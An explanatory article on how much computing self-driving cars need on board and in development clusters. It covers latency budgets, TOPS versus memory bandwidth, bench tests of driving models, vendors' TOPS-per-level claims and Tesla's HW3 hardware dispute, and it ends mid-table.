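# On-board and off-board computation for self-driving vehicles: how much computing driving takes and how development clusters are sized

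## The computer in the car and the computers in the data centre

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software take over some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Most of that software now consists of neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters, and inference runs the finished network on new input without changing them. According to *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025), a study of small NVIDIA computers, inference needs one forward pass through the network, while training also needs a backward pass, which traces the error back to each parameter, and then a step that updates the parameters.

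The computer in a self-driving car does inference on the road, where it has to turn sensor data into steering and braking within a fraction of a second. All the processing it does while the car drives is on-board computation. Off-board computation happens outside the vehicle, in a data centre or a roadside computer. A development cluster is the set of data-centre machines on which a developer trains driving models, runs simulations of them and processes recorded data. *In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles*, a product page from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists three computers rather than two because NVIDIA separates the machines for training from those for simulation.

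### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The word "self-driving" covers systems with very different duties. The industry's usual scale, set out in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises constantly. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, describes that human's role as "You are driving", even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3 a human must take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as the streets of one city, and no human has to stand ready. In everyday use, "driver assistance" means Level 2 and "driverless operation" means Level 4, although SAE uses "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system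 either steers or controls speed.

The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on one road and at Level 4 on another. Levels are defined by the roles of the human and the system, so adding computing power does not by itself put a car at Level 4. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road under cruise control still has the role of driver. In practice, a driverless system does demand more of the computer, because it needs its own backup, while a supervised system relies on a human.

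### One camera frame through the car

A camera chip reads out its image line by line, so processing starts before the frame is complete. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described its own sensor processor at the Hot Chips conference. Image processing on that chip runs only a few hundred lines behind the read-out, according to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This processing corrects colour, removes noise by comparing successive frames, and cuts out the regions that the neural networks need.

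Perception comes next and turns pixels into a description of the street. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage in a production car computer at Sony Honda Mobility. One part of the network extracts features from each camera image. A second part projects them onto a shared view from above and merges them with lidar (laser ranging) and radar. The network outputs three-dimensional objects, lanes, and a map of which space is occupied. Slower networks, such as the one that reads road signs, deliver their results separately. The software shifts those results in time to match the camera's exposure, because otherwise the car would combine a newer view of the lane with an older view of the objects in it.

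Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds, and planning picks a path for the car. Some systems do both in one network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that predicts the behaviour of others and generates the car's own trajectories, which a separate layer of software checks. The planner that Saito and colleagues describe outputs 50 points, a tenth of a second apart, covering five seconds. In the last step, actuation, a motion controller converts the points into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

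The whole chain from camera shutter to planner output took 296 milliseconds on average, within a budget of 350. A new frame enters every 100 milliseconds, so about three frames are in progress at different stages at any time. At 100 km/h, the car covers about eight metres while one frame is processed. These figures are favourable because they exclude actuation and come from stationary, defined scenarios. The engineers warn that a street with more objects and lanes can lengthen the times, and they give no worst-case bound.

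### The same recording in the data centre

After the trip, the frame no longer has to be processed urgently, but it is one of a great many. According to NVIDIA's *Training AI for Self-Driving Vehicles*, a planning article from 2017, one two-megapixel camera at 30 frames per second produces 1,440 megabits of raw data per second. That is about 650 gigabytes an hour, and a car has several cameras. The article describes a largely manual process in which engineers move the recordings from the car to the data centre and store them, human annotators mark every pedestrian, car and lane, and the developer trains on the labelled data.

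Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a more automated version of the loop, which runs across exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Suppose the frame shows a cyclist swerving around an open car door, and the self-driving car braked late. An evaluation model, the Critic, flags the event in the driving log. Waymo's systems then extract that part of the recording, and labelling software marks what it contains. The systems also generate better responses to the event to use as training examples. The large models trained this way are too slow for the car's time limits, so Waymo distils them, training smaller models to imitate them.

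The new software then has to drive in simulation. Replaying the recording gives an open-loop test, in which the surrounding traffic repeats what it did that day regardless of what the new software does. In a closed-loop test, the simulated cyclist reacts if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording. Closed-loop simulation takes more computing because the simulator has to generate a world instead of playing one back, and developers run a lot of it. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of virtual driving, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on roads at the time. The software goes out to the fleet only after the company's safety review finds no unreasonable risk, and the cars then record new frames with it.

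### A deadline in the car, throughput in the cluster

The two jobs suit different computers, and the clearest difference is batch size, the number of inputs a chip processes together. Large batches are efficient because the chip fetches each parameter from memory once and applies it to many inputs. A cluster can use batches as large as its memory allows, but a car that waited to collect eight frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera would hold the first for 233 milliseconds before processing it. Small batches can still use a chip efficiently. *GTR* (2026), a paper on efficient vision networks, reports that single images took between 2.3 and 8.8 milliseconds on NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor, a current car chip. Batches of eight raised the peak rate for one small detector to 571 images per second, but throughput for the largest images was higher when they were processed one at a time.

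Industry benchmarks also measure the two kinds of computer differently. The tests for car computers in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* feed in one sample at a time and measure the 99.9th-percentile latency, the time within which 999 of 1,000 answers arrive. The slowest answers matter because a car that plans ten times a second will get a one-in-a-thousand slow answer about every 100 seconds. Training benchmarks measure how long a whole training run takes. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page lists an entry in which 8,192 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for neural networks) trained one language model together. Usually, each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes its own small share of the data and exchanges corrections with the rest. A slow GPU delays the others, which adds time and expense but doesn't put anyone in danger.

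The car also imposes physical limits. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) puts the power draw of car chips at tens to hundreds of watts and the life of a passenger car at 9 to 23 years. Heat has to leave a closed compartment in summer. Waymo uses liquid cooling, and ServeTheHome noted a coolant temperature of 60°C for cars standing in the Phoenix sun. A carmaker has to guess years ahead how much computing its software will need, whereas a cluster operator who runs short can add machines.

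### The units, and why peak TOPS can mislead

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* explains that each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. Multiplying 1,000 pairs of numbers and summing the products therefore takes about 2,000 operations, and a 100-TOPS chip could in theory do this 50 billion times a second. A FLOP is a single operation on floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. FLOP measure the amount of work, while FLOP per second measure how fast it is done. A network that needs 50 billion FLOP per frame needs 500 billion FLOP per second to process ten frames per second.

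The number format determines how many bits the chip uses for each value. INT8 stores a whole number in eight bits, which allows 256 possible values, and FP16 stores a floating-point number in 16 bits. A model with a billion parameters takes up one gigabyte in INT8 and two in FP16. Chips process shorter numbers faster. Waymo's sensor chip reaches 160 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in INT8 and 80 in FP16. Shorter numbers are also less precise, and the rounding can make the model less accurate. Shojaei and colleagues accept a benchmark result only if the compressed network keeps 99 or 99.9 per cent of the accuracy it had in 32-bit format, depending on the task.

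Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. NVIDIA lists 273 gigabytes per second for Thor, so reading that one-gigabyte model once takes 3.7 milliseconds, however fast the chip can do arithmetic. The B100, a data-centre GPU, moves 8 terabytes per second according to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), so it would need about 0.13 milliseconds.

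Latency is the delay from a sensor reading to the action based on it. Developers often quote only the network's inference time, which is shorter. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a driving model on a full-size test car. Inference took 1.03 seconds, but the plan was not ready until 1.50 seconds after the camera read its newest frame. Converting images and passing data between programs accounted for most of the difference.

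Redundancy is spare computing that can take over when a part fails. Two 500-TOPS computers that share the work can be advertised as 1,000 TOPS. If one fails, only 500 TOPS remain, so everything the car needs to stay safe must run within that limit. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* describes a redundant pair that normally runs as one unit, and either half can carry on if the other fails.

One problem with peak TOPS is that the same chip can have several ratings. NVIDIA rates its Thor module for robots at 2,070, 1,035 or 517 trillion operations per second. The highest figure assumes four-bit numbers and a "sparse" network, one with zeros that the chip can skip; the lowest assumes eight-bit numbers and no skipping. A comparison of two chips that ignores these assumptions can be wrong by a factor of four.

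The larger problem is that real networks seldom reach the peak. On Orin, the generation before Thor, Prashanthi and colleagues measured 14.7 trillion FLOP per second against a theoretical 42, although they derived the 42 by rule of thumb and concede that it may be too high. Measured memory bandwidth came closer to its rating, at 164 of 205 gigabytes per second. From Orin to Thor, NVIDIA's INT8 rating rose about fourfold but memory bandwidth rose by only a third, and a chip like Thor can reach its peak only on networks that do many operations per byte fetched from memory. *GTR* puts the threshold at 1,032 FLOP per byte. Its vision networks fell well short of that on six tasks and at four model sizes, even after optimisation, so more TOPS would have helped them little.

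### Running a model and driving safely

Public debate about self-driving hardware tends to confuse whether a computer can run a given model in time with whether that model, running in time, drives safely without a human. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that benchmark papers often underreport latency, memory and power, so a model can look strong offline while it remains unclear whether the car's computer can run it in time.

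Huang and colleagues tested driving models in a car on a 143-metre route with one right turn, at no more than 4 metres per second and with a safety driver. They set a deadline of 1.2 seconds from camera to plan. The two models with the highest benchmark scores missed the deadline on the car's own computer, and neither finished any of its five trips. A smaller model, LTF, met the deadline and finished all five. After further training on local recordings, LTF ran as fast as before and its error on held-out recordings fell, but it drifted out of its lane on both of its test trips.

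So a model can pass the first test and fail the second. Lateness may not explain all of the slow models' failures, since one missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, and LTF still finished all three trips when the researchers delayed its plans by a full second. The trials show that a chip's speed and a model's competence need separate evidence, but they used one car on one short route at walking to jogging speeds, so they can't establish how much delay would be tolerable in city traffic.

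On the second question, Waymo calls the step-by-step improvement of driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit". Waymo has a commercial stake in that view, but the underlying point about evidence is valid. Miles driven under human supervision cannot show what would have happened if the human had not stepped in.

Several kinds of evidence help show how much computing autonomy needs. Calculations and bench tests can establish whether a chip runs a particular model in time, but not which model driving requires. Cars on the road show that a particular computer was enough for a particular kind of operation, though a less powerful one might also have been enough. Network tests and energy models help determine whether some of the computation could be done outside the car. For the development cluster, planning calculations convert data volumes and waiting times into numbers of machines,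 and controlled training experiments measure how error falls as models, datasets and the amount of computation used in training grow. Company disclosures list the computing hardware developers bought but rarely include estimates of their needs.

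## Calculations and bench tests: what a car must compute in real time

### How long the car can wait

A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 6.9 metres in 500. At 120 km/h the distances are 3.3 and 16.7 metres. The car travels these distances before it begins to respond, so they add to its braking distance. With firm braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 69 metres from 120 km/h. Half a second of delay lengthens the stopping distance by more than half at 50 km/h and by about a quarter at 120 km/h.

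In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues set a deadline of 100 milliseconds, with a new result at least ten times a second. They based this on human reaction times because regulators had given no number. A driver who expects trouble takes about 600 milliseconds to react and an unprepared one about 850, while the fastest human actions take 100 to 150. A machine that finishes within 100 milliseconds is at least as fast as any of these. The target is sensible, but the derivation doesn't show that a car with a delay of 150 milliseconds would crash.

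Simulations give mixed results on how much slower computing harms driving. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving networks with added delay. With up to 100 milliseconds of delay, the networks completed at least 91 per cent of their routes, but with 200 milliseconds they completed at most 8 per cent. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports a much smaller effect, with a composite driving score rising by only 20 per cent when the frame rate increased from one per second to 20.

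Huang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for part of the difference. A controller that repeats the last command until a new one arrives soon goes wrong, while one that follows the last planned path and corrects itself with fresh readings of the car's own motion is out of date only about changes in the street since the plan was made. Speed matters too, so a deadline applies only to a particular car, controller and type of road. Saito and colleagues' production computer has a deadline of 350 milliseconds, but they don't explain in their paper how they derived it.

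Waiting for data takes up some of the available time. In an early version of the same computer, the step that merges the results of several networks ran every 100 milliseconds, and one late input could delay the whole chain by another 100 milliseconds. The engineers removed the wait by starting the step as soon as matching data arrived.

### From pixels to operations

NVIDIA's *DRIVE Hyperion*, a reference design for carmakers, has 14 outward-facing cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. The cameras dominate the data. Suppose each has eight megapixels, runs at 30 frames per second and produces three bytes per pixel:

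14 cameras × 8 million pixels × 30 frames × 3 bytes ≈ 10 gigabytes per second

With two-megapixel cameras, the total is 2.5 gigabytes per second. Even the larger stream is a modest load for a current car chip, because writing it to memory and reading it back once uses about 20 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 7 per cent of the 273 that NVIDIA lists for Thor.

The expense comes from what the networks do with each pixel. The arithmetic follows a simple formula:

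rated TOPS needed = operations per frame × frames per second ÷ share of peak achieved

The eight-megapixel cameras deliver 3.4 billion pixels per second. If the networks spend 100,000 operations on each pixel, an illustrative round number, they need 336 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Chips do not reach their peak speed in practice. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) assumes 40 per cent of peak for NVIDIA's Orin and calls this relatively optimistic; the measurement by Prashanthi and colleagues works out at 35 per cent. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) gives 42 per cent on an AMD chip, for a stage limited by arithmetic. At 40 per cent, the 14 cameras need a chip rated at 840 TOPS.

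A developer can reduce the requirement for the same 14 cameras from 840 rated TOPS to 70 by processing fewer and smaller images. In Saito and colleagues' car, the cameras deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds, but the main processing chain starts only every 100 milliseconds, which cuts the work to a third. Halving the width and height of each image cuts the remaining work to a quarter.

It is less clear how much smaller images impair driving. Lin and colleagues cite an object detector whose accuracy rose from 80.3 to 87.4 per cent when its input resolution doubled. Huang and colleagues measured how far a model's planned path moved when they degraded its images. At an equal number of pixels, cropping the edges moved the path 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as blurring the whole picture. By that measure, using coarser images is a safer way to save computation than cropping, but the average shift in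 the path can be small even when the car no longer detects a pedestrian.

### When memory is the limit

The newest driving models are often vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce a path for the car. Many first write a short line of reasoning. They process everything as tokens, small units such as a patch of an image or a piece of a word. For each token, the chip does roughly two operations per parameter. It can process all the image tokens together, reading each parameter from memory once, but it has to write text one token at a time because each token depends on the one before, so it reads the parameters again for every token.

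A standard estimate calculates the time each stage needs for arithmetic and for moving data, and takes the longer of the two. For example, a model with three billion INT8 parameters occupies three gigabytes. We assume it runs on a Thor chip and achieves 40 per cent of the chip's 1,000 INT8 TOPS and all of its memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second.

| Work in one cycle | Operations | Time for arithmetic | Data read | Time for reading |
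|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 image tokens together | 6 trillion | 15 ms | 3 GB | 11 ms |
| 16 text tokens, one by one | 0.1 trillion | 0.2 ms | 48 GB | 176 ms |

Without text, the cycle takes 15 milliseconds, so the car could run the model more than 60 times a second. At 10 to 20 cycles per second, reading the parameters uses only 30 to 60 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. With 16 tokens of text, the cycle takes 191 milliseconds, or about five cycles per second. Running ten cycles per second would need 510 gigabytes per second and running 20 would need 1,020, far more than the chip's bandwidth. Doubling that bandwidth would save 88 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 4 from doubling the chip's TOPS. Storing the parameters in four bits would also halve the time spent reading them and bring the cycle to 103 milliseconds, just short of ten cycles per second.

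The example leaves out the network that encodes the images, the part that draws the path, and all intermediate results, so a real model would be slower. Measurements on robots, which use the same kind of model, agree with its main point. According to *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026), Thor has five times the computing power of Orin but ran the tested models only 1.4 times as fast, about in line with its one-third greater memory bandwidth.

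Estimates of this sort are lower bounds. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) uses the method to estimate that one model would take 108 milliseconds on a desktop GPU, where arithmetic is the limit, and 340 milliseconds on Thor, where memory is the limit. The measured median on the desktop GPU was 225 milliseconds, about twice the estimate. Part of such a gap arises because memory bandwidth in practice is lower than the rated figure. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) reports a measured 253 gigabytes per second on the robot version of Thor. Starting each small piece of GPU work also takes time, and a model may need hundreds of pieces.

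### The price of a second computer

If a car has two computers and each must be able to drive it alone, every figure above doubles. NVIDIA lists a system power of 350 watts for its Thor development kit, so two would draw up to 700 watts. Lin and colleagues add 77 per cent for the air conditioning that removes the heat, which brings the total to about 1.2 kilowatts. Their rule of thumb is that a petrol car loses one mile per gallon for every 400 watts, so the second computer and its cooling would reduce fuel economy by about 1.5 miles per gallon. These are upper figures because a production board can draw less than a development kit and the car can use the heat in winter.

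A backup that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can run a smaller model on a smaller chip instead of duplicating the main computer. Aircraft often carry three computers, because a disagreement between only two doesn't show which is wrong. Running two planners on one chip gives weaker protection, because it guards against a bad plan but not against failure of the chip. Saito and colleagues do this with a single end-to-end network and a chain of separate networks, which each plan a path in the same cycle. Software switches to the chain when the end-to-end network's path departs from the route or breaks traffic rules.

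### A bench test from 2018

Lin and colleagues also built a complete system from public software that had done well in competitions. It included a network that detects objects, another that tracks them, a program that locates the car by comparing the view with a stored map, and a planner. They ran the system on recorded street scenes and measured its 99.99th-percentile latency, the processing time that only one frame in 10,000 exceeds. At ten frames per second, that is about one frame every 17 minutes.

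On a server with 16 processor cores, that latency was 9.1 seconds. Detection, tracking and localisation took up more than 94 per cent of the computation. With all three on GPUs, the slower of the two parallel branches took 54 milliseconds, and the best mix of hardware brought the total down to 16.1 milliseconds. That mix includes custom chips that the team did not build, and the figures for them came partly from published designs and partly from a simulated circuit.

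Localisation on the ordinary processor averaged 41 milliseconds, well within the deadline, but its 99.99th percentile was 294 milliseconds, which missed the deadline.

Power was the other obstacle. The three tasks drew 162 watts on GPUs for a single camera. The team assumed eight cameras, each with its own copy of the computer, and another 110 watts to store a map of the United States. With cooling, the total came to about 2.5 kilowatts, which cut the calculated range of a small electric car by up to 12 per cent. Custom chips kept the loss to about 2 per cent. None of the combinations could keep up with cameras above Full HD resolution (about two megapixels).

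The latency and power figures are as dated as the hardware, and a full copy of the system for each camera is no longer the usual design. The approach is less dated, especially its attention to rare slow frames and to cooling. But the software only processed recordings and never steered a car, so the test doesn't show whether a car with this system could have driven itself.

### Driving models on current car chips

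In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, an open ten-billion-parameter driving model from NVIDIA that generates about 16 tokens of reasoning before it produces a path. On a workstation GPU, one cycle took 717 milliseconds: 87 to encode the images, 165 to read them into the language model, 272 to generate the reasoning and 193 to produce the path. On the robot version of Thor, the cycle took 3.77 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres.

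The team then made each stage more efficient. The model processes four successive frames from each of four cameras. Three of each camera's four frames were already processed in the previous cycle, so the software now reuses those results. A small helper network drafts several words of reasoning at once and the large model checks them together, which takes fewer passes through memory. The path-drawing part refines its answer in eight steps, and the software skips the recalculation in four of them. Finally, the team reduced most of the language model's parameters from 16 bits to four. Memory use fell from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes.

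Together with tighter low-level code, these changes cut the time per plan to 151 milliseconds on the workstation and 944 milliseconds on Thor. Thor became four times faster with no change to its rating, but it still produced only about one plan per second. Generating six alternative paths, which a planner may want to choose from, took 1.52 seconds.

The changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The best of six predicted paths was off by 0.84 metres on average, compared with 0.77 before. In closed-loop simulation on 100 recorded scenes, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, but with so few scenes the difference could be chance. Both rates are far too high for a car without a supervising human.

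Results on the older Orin are similar. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) covers two driving models on an Orin computer mounted in a vehicle. Better software cut one model's run time from 1,710 to 870 milliseconds and the other's from 5,105 to 3,733. Car chips of 2026 can run a set of small vision networks on schedule, as Saito and colleagues' production system does, but they struggle with the largest models that reason in text.

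Bench figures from different teams are hard to compare. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists two timings for a model called ORION, about 1,106 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre GPU, as reported by another team, and 251 milliseconds on a desktop RTX 4090. The A100 has the higher memory bandwidth, so most of the gap probably comes from the software and from what each team included in its timing. For a small planner, *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) derives either 58 to 60 or 36 to 38 frames per second on the same type of GPU, depending on which published model is used for comparison. Results also depend on the power setting. On the robot version of Thor, the 70-watt and 90-watt modes switch off 8 of the GPU's 20 processing blocks, so a result at full power may not hold in a car with a tight energy budget.

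According to *VLA-HWBench*, once engineers have optimised the software, memory bandwidth limits the stages where the model handles few tokens, the GPU's low-level programs limit image processing, and the CPU limits input preparation.

### Where the "TOPS per level" figures come from

Chip makers have nonetheless attached TOPS figures to automation levels for years. NVIDIA (2017) presented Pegasus, a 320-TOPS computer, as the one for Level 5 robotaxis, and said driverless cars needed "easily 50 to 100 times" as much computing as the most advanced cars of the day. It listed the tasks behind this estimate but did not count the operations for any of them. The tasks were seeing in all directions in high resolution, locating the car to the centimetre, tracking other road users and planning a path, all with redundancy.

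Tesla and NVIDIA argued over such numbers in April 2019. Tesla had told investors that its two-chip computer delivered 144 TOPS, compared with 21 for NVIDIA's Xavier chip. Csongor replied for NVIDIA in the blog post *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* that Xavier delivered 30 TOPS and was a single chip for driver assistance. He argued that the fair comparison was with Pegasus, which combined two sets of processors at 160 TOPS each.

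NVIDIA was right that the comparison was mismatched, since Tesla had compared a full computer with a single driver-assistance chip. But comparing 320 TOPS with 144 is hardly more conclusive than comparing 144 with 21. NVIDIA's reply omitted power draw, memory bandwidth (on which Tesla's computer later fell short) and the time either machine took to run any driving network. It also counted both halves of Pegasus. If half of each computer failed, Pegasus would have 160 TOPS left and Tesla's computer 72. Csongor and Tesla agreed that self-driving needs a great deal of computing, and both companies had an interest in promoting that view.

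A year later the figure for Level 5 had grown sixfold. Shapiro's *NVIDIA DRIVE Gets Amped* announced a robotaxi computer with 2,000 TOPS. A slide in NVIDIA's *GTC2020 Keynote* (2020) listed 10 TOPS and 5 watts for driver assistance, 200 TOPS and 45 watts for "L2+" (an industry label for advanced supervised driving), and 2,000 TOPS and 800 watts for Level 5. The Level 5 figures were totals for two Orin chips and two large GPUs, according to AnandTech's *Nvidia Announces New Drive Platforms With Orin and Ampere* (2020).

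Other estimates differ widely. A slide in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Semiconductor and AV Projections* (2021) says highly automated driving needs more than one petaflops (a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second) within about 100 watts, citing a *Wired* article about the power consumption of self-driving cars and an NVIDIA chip. According to Yole Group's *TOPS Priorities Shift for Datacenter on Wheels*, Mobileye, which sells both chips and driving systems, said in 2022 that 176 TOPS would be enough for privately owned autonomous cars. SemiWiki's summary of a white paper by the chip-design firm Expedera mentions observers who expect Level 5 to need 3,000 or 4,000 TOPS.

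| Year | Issuer | Peak rating | Claimed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | NVIDIA | 320 TOPS | Level 5 |
| 2020 | NVIDIA | 200 TOPS | L2+ |
| 2020 | NVIDIA | 2,000 TOPS | Level 5 |
| 2021 | Sandia National Laboratories | over 1 petaflops | highly automated driving |
| 2022 | Mobileye | 176 TOPS | consumer autonomous cars |
| Current | NVIDIA, two Orin chips | about 508 TOPS | up to Level 3 |
| Current | NVIDIA, two Thor chips | 2,000 TOPS (INT8) | up to Level 4 |

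NVIDIA's stated requirement for Level 5 rose between 2017 and 2020 along with the capacity of its best computer, although the definition of Level 5 did not change. When NVIDIA introduced the Orin chip in 2019, it promised a family of platforms from Level 2 to Level 5, but it now offers a pair of Orin chips for Level 3 at most. The figures are best read as showing where a computer sits in a company's product range. Mobileye, which gives a lower figure, has lower-rated chips to sell, and the same commercial interest applies to a study it paid for. Mobileye's *Why TOPs Aren’t Tops When It Comes to AV Processors* (2020) quotes that study as finding that a raw TOPS count "is not a useful metric" for judging room for growth, but the bench results above support the finding.

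### Which model the car needs

Every calculation so far assumes a particular model, and the choice of model affects the result more than anything else. Huang and colleagues timed a range of driving models on one desktop GPU and scored them from 0 to 100 on recorded drives, combining safety, comfort and progress.

| Model | Time per plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only the car's own state | 0.12 ms | 65.5 |
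| LTF | 69 ms | 84.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 85 ms | 88.1 |
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 513 ms | 90.4 |
| DriveVA, 5 billion parameters | 947 ms | 91.2 |

DriveVA takes eleven times as long as DiffusionDrive and scores three points higher. The larger model may gain those points by avoiding crashes in rare situations or by driving slightly more smoothly, but we can't tell which from the score. A network without any camera scores 65.5, so a good part of the scale depends little on seeing the road.

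Huang and colleagues use inference time only to reject models. A computer sized for DriveVA would need to be nearly 14 times as fast as one sized for LTF, but no bench test can establish which model a driverless car needs, or whether either is good enough.

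## Evidence from cars on the road: Tesla's in-car computers

Tesla made an early forecast of how much computing a driverless car needs when it sold cars with a fixed computer and told buyers that later software would let the cars drive without supervision. About four million cars have a computer called HW3, the oldest of them since 2019, so the forecast has been tested publicly for years. Tesla has since conceded that HW3 is not enough for unsupervised driving, and now makes the same forecast for the next computer, AI4.

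### HW3 and AI4

HW3 (Hardware 3) is a circuit board with two copies of a chip that Tesla designed. Tesla rates each chip at 72 TOPS and 68 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. In 2019 it said the whole board drew 72 watts, about a fifth of what NVIDIA lists for a Thor development kit. Each chip has its own memory, and Tesla described the pair as redundant.

According to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), a German news article, AI4 (also called Hardware 4 or HW4) followed in 2023, though Tesla's German factory fitted HW3 until the spring of 2024. Like HW3, AI4 has two chips. Each has 16 gigabytes of GDDR6, a fast memory type developed for graphics cards, whereas HW3 uses LPDDR4, which is slower but uses less power.

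Tesla has said less about how much arithmetic AI4 can do. In 2024 the car news site autoevolution described the computer as three to eight times as powerful as HW3, which is too wide a range to use in calculations. At that time AI4 cars still ran HW3's software by emulating the older computer, so AI4's early record in customers' cars is a poor guide to what it can do.

### How the forecast changed

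Tesla had been promising buyers unsupervised driving since its second-generation computer. When that computer fell short, the company replaced it with HW3 (Electrek, 2025). In March 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that everyone who had bought the Full Self-Driving (FSD) software would get the new computer free. In the post, reproduced by Teslarati, he stressed that the cars needed no new sensors or wiring.

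Tesla then told buyers that every car had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving", and some paid up to $15,000 for the software, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026). In January 2025 Musk admitted that HW3 was not powerful enough for unsupervised driving, but he backed away from the admission later that year.

He returned to the subject on a call with investors on 22 April 2026, saying that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He explained that HW3 has only one-eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, which he called the choke point for "an auto-regressive transformer". Such a network produces its output piece by piece, so memory bandwidth limits its speed, as it did for the text-writing models in the bench tests.

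On the same call Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, promised HW3 owners a distilled version of the FSD v14 that runs on AI4, with basically all the features of the original. Tesla began sending out this "v14 Lite" in June, according to a report in a Chinese business daily, *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026). The driver still has to supervise it. Version 15, which began reaching North American cars on 21 November, runs only on AI4. Musk has neither promised nor ruled out a version for HW3.

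At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, an owner asked about HW3's low memory bandwidth. Musk repeated that the gap to AI4 is about eightfold, but added that Tesla had designed for a threefold gap. He blamed an outside supplier's circuit design in the chip's network controller and said it was like a hardware defect, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site. "Network" here presumably means the wiring that carries data inside the chip. Musk didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault.

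### The retrofit

In April Musk offered HW3 owners who had bought FSD either a discount on trading in their car for one with AI4 or an upgrade to the car they had. The upgrade is a bigger job than the 2019 exchange because Tesla has to replace the cameras as well as the computer. Musk said service centres would be too slow, so Tesla would set up "micro-factories" in large cities. He expected it would eventually make sense to convert every HW3 car, since they could not join Tesla's driverless taxi fleet without the conversion.

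Six months later, shareholders asked when owners would get a clear plan. The question ranked fifth among those submitted for the October earnings call, backed by 652,900 shares. Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). In December, Musk again offered FSD buyers a discount on a new car, to which they can transfer the software for free. He gave no amount or starting date and announced no retrofit.

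The cost to Tesla depends on which owners would qualify. WinFuture cites an estimate that only about 300,000 HW3 owners, or roughly one in thirteen, bought the software outright. Tesla would still need a suitable board for their cars, and the most likely candidate was a planned chip that it has reportedly dropped. More than 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined an initiative organised in the Netherlands that is preparing legal action. They want a refund for the software and compensation for their cars' lost value.

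### Checking the bandwidth figures

Published figures for AI4's memory bandwidth differ. Electrek gave about 384 gigabytes per second in April 2026, but WinFuture's December article, which draws on later Electrek reporting, gives 224. Doubling 224 to count both chips gives 448, so that doesn't explain the difference.

Musk's ratios help to choose between 224 and 384 gigabytes per second. The lower figure is 3.3 times HW3's specified 68 gigabytes per second, and the higher is 5.6 times. Musk said the design called for a ratio of three, which fits 224. One-eighth of 224 is 28, the figure Electrek calculated for HW3's effective bandwidth. HW3 would then deliver about 41 per cent of its specified bandwidth.

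The estimate of 28 gigabytes per second for HW3 is probably a little high, because it assumes that AI4 reaches its full rated bandwidth, and chips seldom do. Prashanthi and colleagues measured Orin at 80 per cent of its rated bandwidth. If AI4 also reaches 80 per cent, it moves 179 gigabytes per second and HW3 moves about 22.

Electrek's April article placed AI4 ahead of both of NVIDIA's car chips. Using 224 gigabytes per second for an AI4 chip puts it slightly ahead of Orin, at 205, but behind Thor, at 273.

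Applying the bandwidth formula to these numbers gives limits on the software. The table uses the three-gigabyte model from the bench calculations and counts only the time one chip takes to read the parameters. The last column assumes that the model processes the camera images in one pass and then generates 16 tokens of text, which requires reading the parameters 17 times.

| Bandwidth of one chip | One reading of 3 GB | Largest model readable 20 times a second | Images plus 16 text tokens |
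|---|---|---|---|
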